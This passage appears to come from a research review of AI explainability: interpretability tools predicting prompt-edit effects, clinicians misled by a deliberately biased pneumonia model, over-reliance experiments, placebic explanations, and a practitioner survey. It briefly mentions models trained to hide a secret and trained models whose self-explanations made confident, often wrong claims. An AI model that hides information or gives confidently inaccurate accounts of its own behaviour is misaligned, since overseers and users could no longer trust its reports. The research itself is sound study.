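Post-hoc rationales helped slightly more than chains of thought in this study, whereas chains of thought helped far more on the Wikipedia questions. The best format evidently depends on the task and on what the predictor already knows.

### Experiments on everyday behaviour

Most of these tests use exam-style questions or tables of data. *Would this change your answer?* instead looks for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real user conversations, then uses experiments to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

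randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With 10 and 2 as inputs, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's response gave 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the experimenters renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also produced the mistake. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

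A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads 30 responses to each prompt and picks out surprising behaviour. It then edits the prompt in several ways, and the model under study produces new responses to each version. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

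These investigations produce claims that a predictor can judge, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by 15 or less. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without an interpretability tool.

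All three tools read the model's internal activity. One answers questions about it, one describes it in sentences, and one breaks it into units with short labels. None of them improved the predictions. The predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a true claim above a false one. For Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar for a second model and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. Another AI model, Claude Fable 5, tried to improve the prompts and settings overnight, but this did not help either.

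The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it produced, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the sentence-writing tool's output explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. The same kinds of tools had worked well on models trained to hide a secret, where a word that appears in the internal activity but not in the conversation reveals the secret. In everyday cases, the cause is usually in the prompt, and the predictor has to work out which part it is.

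This negative result applies to three methods of reading internal activity, not to feature attribution. The experimenters barred tools that change the prompt or the model's internal activity, because using them would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to anticipate. An attribution method that replaced "max" and "min" with neutral text and reran Gemma would probably have found the cause. The claims also come from behaviour with a fairly clear cause in the prompt, so the three methods might do better where no simple edit can reveal the answer.

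Training on these investigations also taught models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident claims about the effects of specific edits, and those claims were often wrong.

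## People shown explanations of wrong answers

A doctor using a diagnostic model needs to know whether its current answer is right, and rarely needs to predict its next one. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) concluded from earlier experiments that explanations usually left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. In theory they should reduce it, because a wrong answer should often come with a reason that looks wrong. The paper's own experiments suggest that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make an answer easier to check.

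### A pneumonia model that relied on age

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would catch a bad model this way. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers trained some models to be biased. One gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia.

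Each clinician read nine vignettes, short descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The first two vignettes came without AI, to measure the clinician's normal accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from standard models and three from biased ones. According to The Hospitalist, the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

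The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. For a biased model, the heatmap highlighted the shortcut the model used, such as low bone density, which indicates a patient's age but not whether they have pneumonia. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

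| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements with a biased model, so a fall of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was mainly in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. The heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore can't rule out a useful effect, but even a reduction of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

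Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice such obviously irrelevant highlights and ignore the predictions. One possible reason they didn't is that a highlighted collarbone shows which part of the image the model used, but not what information it took from there. A clinician had to realise that bones reveal age, and then that the model was using age to diagnose pneumonia. The students who saw snow highlighted behind a husky had an easier inference to make, and they were asked how the classifier worked. The clinicians were also answering a web survey, with no real patient at risk, and were younger than average for their profession.

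People can follow a wrong suggestion even when they have the expertise to reject it, and an explanation would have to overcome this tendency. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

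Later studies of clinicians have had mixed results. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports that ten clinicians who saw explanations followed the model 86% of the time on average, even when it was wrong. The more experienced clinicians followed it more often, the opposite of the pattern among the radiologists. However, the cases the model got wrong were also harder, so the clinicians may have had little reason to disagree.

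*MDEF-AI* cites systematic reviews in which explanations did not consistently increase clinicians' trust or improve their decisions. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, includes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The review also found that clinicians relied too much on the AI in some studies, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

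### Written reasons or a probability

A model can also give written reasons with its answer, or an estimated probability that the answer is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two on RAVEN puzzles, in which people choose one of eight pictures to complete a pattern.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer at each stage.

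| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. The explanation did not improve their accuracy, though with so few students, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

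A second experiment randomly assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the model's probability for each of the eight options. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. They measured agreement, the share of correct AI answers that students accepted, and error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that students replaced with the right one. A student's expected accuracy is then

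accuracy = 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery

With written explanations, agreement was 84.2% and recovery was 16.2%, which gives an accuracy of 57.0%. With probabilities, agreement was 75.8% and recovery was 37.5%, which gives 60.5%. Accuracy was similar, but students with written explanations corrected less than half as many of the AI's mistakes.

That difference could still be luck. The revised version of the paper describes the advantage of probabilities more cautiously than the first, as a pattern in the sample, because the differences in recovery among the four groups with AI support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). If the kind of support made no difference, differences at least this large would occur in about one in 18 experiments. Each group had only 80 chances to correct a mistake, and students corrected 13 with written explanations and 30 with probabilities.

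The comparison also involved two AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers with written explanations, while DCNet, a network built for these puzzles, supplied the ones with probabilities. One system's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Low recovery is also not quite the same as over-reliance, since a student who rejected a wrong answer but picked another wrong one didn't count as recovering. Students working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so this probably happened often.

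Written explanations did much better in a third experiment, which involved 80 students and used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, explanations and probabilities, and was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Support for the logic questions | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
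| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students with the model's explanations were more accurate than the model. The paper reports exactly the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake, so the advantage in recovery is less certain than the one in accuracy. Even these students left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

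Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to compare with a written question than with a visual pattern. The models' probabilities may also matter. On the puzzles, DCNet often spread its probabilities over several options, which could give a student reason to be careful. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 was often almost certain of a wrong answer, so its probabilities gave no such reason. The experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

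A program can also use the probabilities directly. The researchers calculated that if a program had accepted DCNet's answer to a puzzle whenever DCNet's top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer, accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. They calculated this after the experiment from the same students' answers, so the method still needs a test on new people.

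More persuasive written explanations don't seem to help people reject wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. Average accuracy didn't improve, and fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, especially when the explanations were longer. People's estimates were more accurate when the style of the explanation matched the model's own confidence.

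### The formats people prefer

A developer can present the same kind of reasoning as a continuous argument, a plan or a list of smaller problems. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people are better at finding mistakes in the formats they prefer. They used GPT-5 to solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then put one error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions. Fifty participants looked for errors in a mix of altered and unaltered solutions.

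| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, then carry it out | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

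Participants most often preferred the format that began with a plan, but they located only 57.1% of the errors in it, compared with 95.5% of those in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A plan may make a solution look well organised while giving the reader more to check. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preference for a format doesn't match how well it helps them evaluate an answer.

The evidence for this mismatch is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The preferred format beat ordinary reasoning by only two votes, 13 to 11. The highest and lowest false-alarm rates are consistent with 5 mistakes in 24 judgements and 2 in 26. Participants also most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and it had the second-highest success rate. The difference between how often participants located errors with the plan and with ordinary reasoning is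 large enough to take seriously, but it may depend on where the researchers put the errors. All the reasoning came from one model, and the formats differed in length and wording.

### Explanations with no content

People may feel satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing. In a 1970s experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people queuing for a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few copies to make, 60% of people agreed if given no reason and 94% if told the researcher was in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier.

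Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) ran a similar study with a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They call an explanation placebic if it has the form of a reason but gives no information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The corresponding real explanation described how the algorithm would calculate calories and nutritional values.

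Thirty participants used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed with two statements, and how many chose the salad.

| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
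| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The placebic explanations produced almost as much trust as the real ones, and slightly more people felt they understood the algorithm with them. The app was a mock-up with fixed recommendations and no algorithm, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that never took place.

Ten people per group is far too few to show that the two kinds of explanation are equally effective, and all the participants had a background in IT. One placebic explanation also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. That promise, rather than the empty reason after it, may have persuaded people to choose the salad.

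The experiment shows why satisfaction ratings are poor evidence of faithfulness. These ratings measure whether people feel they were given a good reason, which depends on things like the explanation's wording and length and what people already believe. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with placebic ones as well as with none, so that researchers can separate the effect of the information from the effect of seeing any explanation.

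Ratings sometimes reflect usefulness. In both of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons, people corrected the largest share of the AI's mistakes with the type of support rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust. This was probabilities for the puzzles and the model's explanations for the logic questions. But the written explanations for the puzzles scored 4.10 out of 5 for understanding, even though students who read them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes.

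Empty or misleading explanations don't always increase reliance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI, whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Some participants saw "bogus" explanations that were plausible but not faithful. Fewer of them followed the AI than in the group without explanations. Most people tended to trust their own intuition, and a specific reason may have given them something to disagree with.

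An explanation that looks strange can also make people trust a good model too little. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them, even though they could observe how often it was right. A developer could therefore get better ratings by choosing explanations that people find sensible, without improving the model or the accuracy of its explanations.

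Automatic measures of text quality have a similar weakness. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) showed that circular text with no explanatory content can score as well as or better than real explanations on standard measures, such as how predictable the words are. The paper proposes new measures that give higher scores to explanations that read like a story, with connected causes and effects.

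However, an explanation that tells a better story can be less accurate. In one example, a program turns SHAP scores for a credit decision into a narrative in which the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount" and then considers the applicant's age. SHAP scores contain no information about the order in which a model used its features, so the sequence is made up.

### When checking is cheap

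Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often accept wrong answers because checking them is not worth the effort. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and each correct answer earns the user £1. A check that always finds and corrects the mistake is worth 20p on average. If the user would give up 30p to avoid the effort of checking, accepting every answer is the sensible choice. An explanation that reduces this amount to 5p would make checking worthwhile, as would raising the reward to £2.

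Five experiments tested this idea with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people over-relied on the AI equally often with and without explanations. When it was harder, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking one took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. Over-reliance also fell when people could earn more for a correct answer. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

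This could account for some of the earlier failures. In one experiment they discuss, people estimated a meal's calories from a photograph, and the AI explained its own estimate by listing the ingredients and their calories. Checking every ingredient took about as much work as estimating the total, so the explanation didn't make the AI's answer easier to check. The same reasoning fits the clinicians, because a heatmap of an X-ray shows where the model found its evidence but doesn't make pneumonia easier to diagnose. A written argument about a logic question can help more, since the reader can compare each step with the text of the question.

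Explanations of maze solutions are unusually easy to check, however, because anyone can see whether the proposed route passes through a wall. A loan officer has no comparable way to check whether an applicant will repay, even when the explanation clearly lists debt and income.

An explanation also doesn't have to be faithful to help someone check an answer. A valid route through a maze proves that the exit is where the AI said it was, even if the AI found it in some other way. A reader can confirm that 36 + 59 = 95 by carrying the 1, as taught in textbooks, although Claude 3.5 Haiku's network added the numbers differently. Such an explanation is enough for someone who only needs the right answer, but not for an auditor who needs to know how the model reached it.

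Designers can also get people to think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers, so overall performance didn't clearly improve.

### What practitioners check

People who produce explanations often don't test whether those explanations are faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Most questions allowed more than one answer. Twenty-four had used feature attribution and named 16 different techniques. The most common goals were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust (20 people each). Eighteen wanted to debug a model, and only three mentioned complying with regulations.

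People chose a method for its convenience more often than for the evidence behind it. Eighteen had chosen one because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and ten because rigorous research supported it.

| How they evaluated the explanations | People (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Used sanity checks | 13 |
| Used quantitative measures | 12 |
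| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |

Eight people are nearly a quarter of the group, and the problem is probably larger than that suggests. Evaluations most often compare explanations with expert knowledge, which tests their plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the model.

Twenty-six of the 34 still thought the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. They may be right, since an attribution can suggest a fault that a developer then confirms by other means, as the tag on the horse photographs did. But people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

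Fifteen people said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and research doesn't give a simple answer. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing tests can disagree about whether the same explanation is faithful. The tests are based on different interpretations of what the explanation means, use different comparisons to check it, and combine the results differently. For example, before testing its explanation of a refusal, a lender has to decide which comparison group the explanation refers to.
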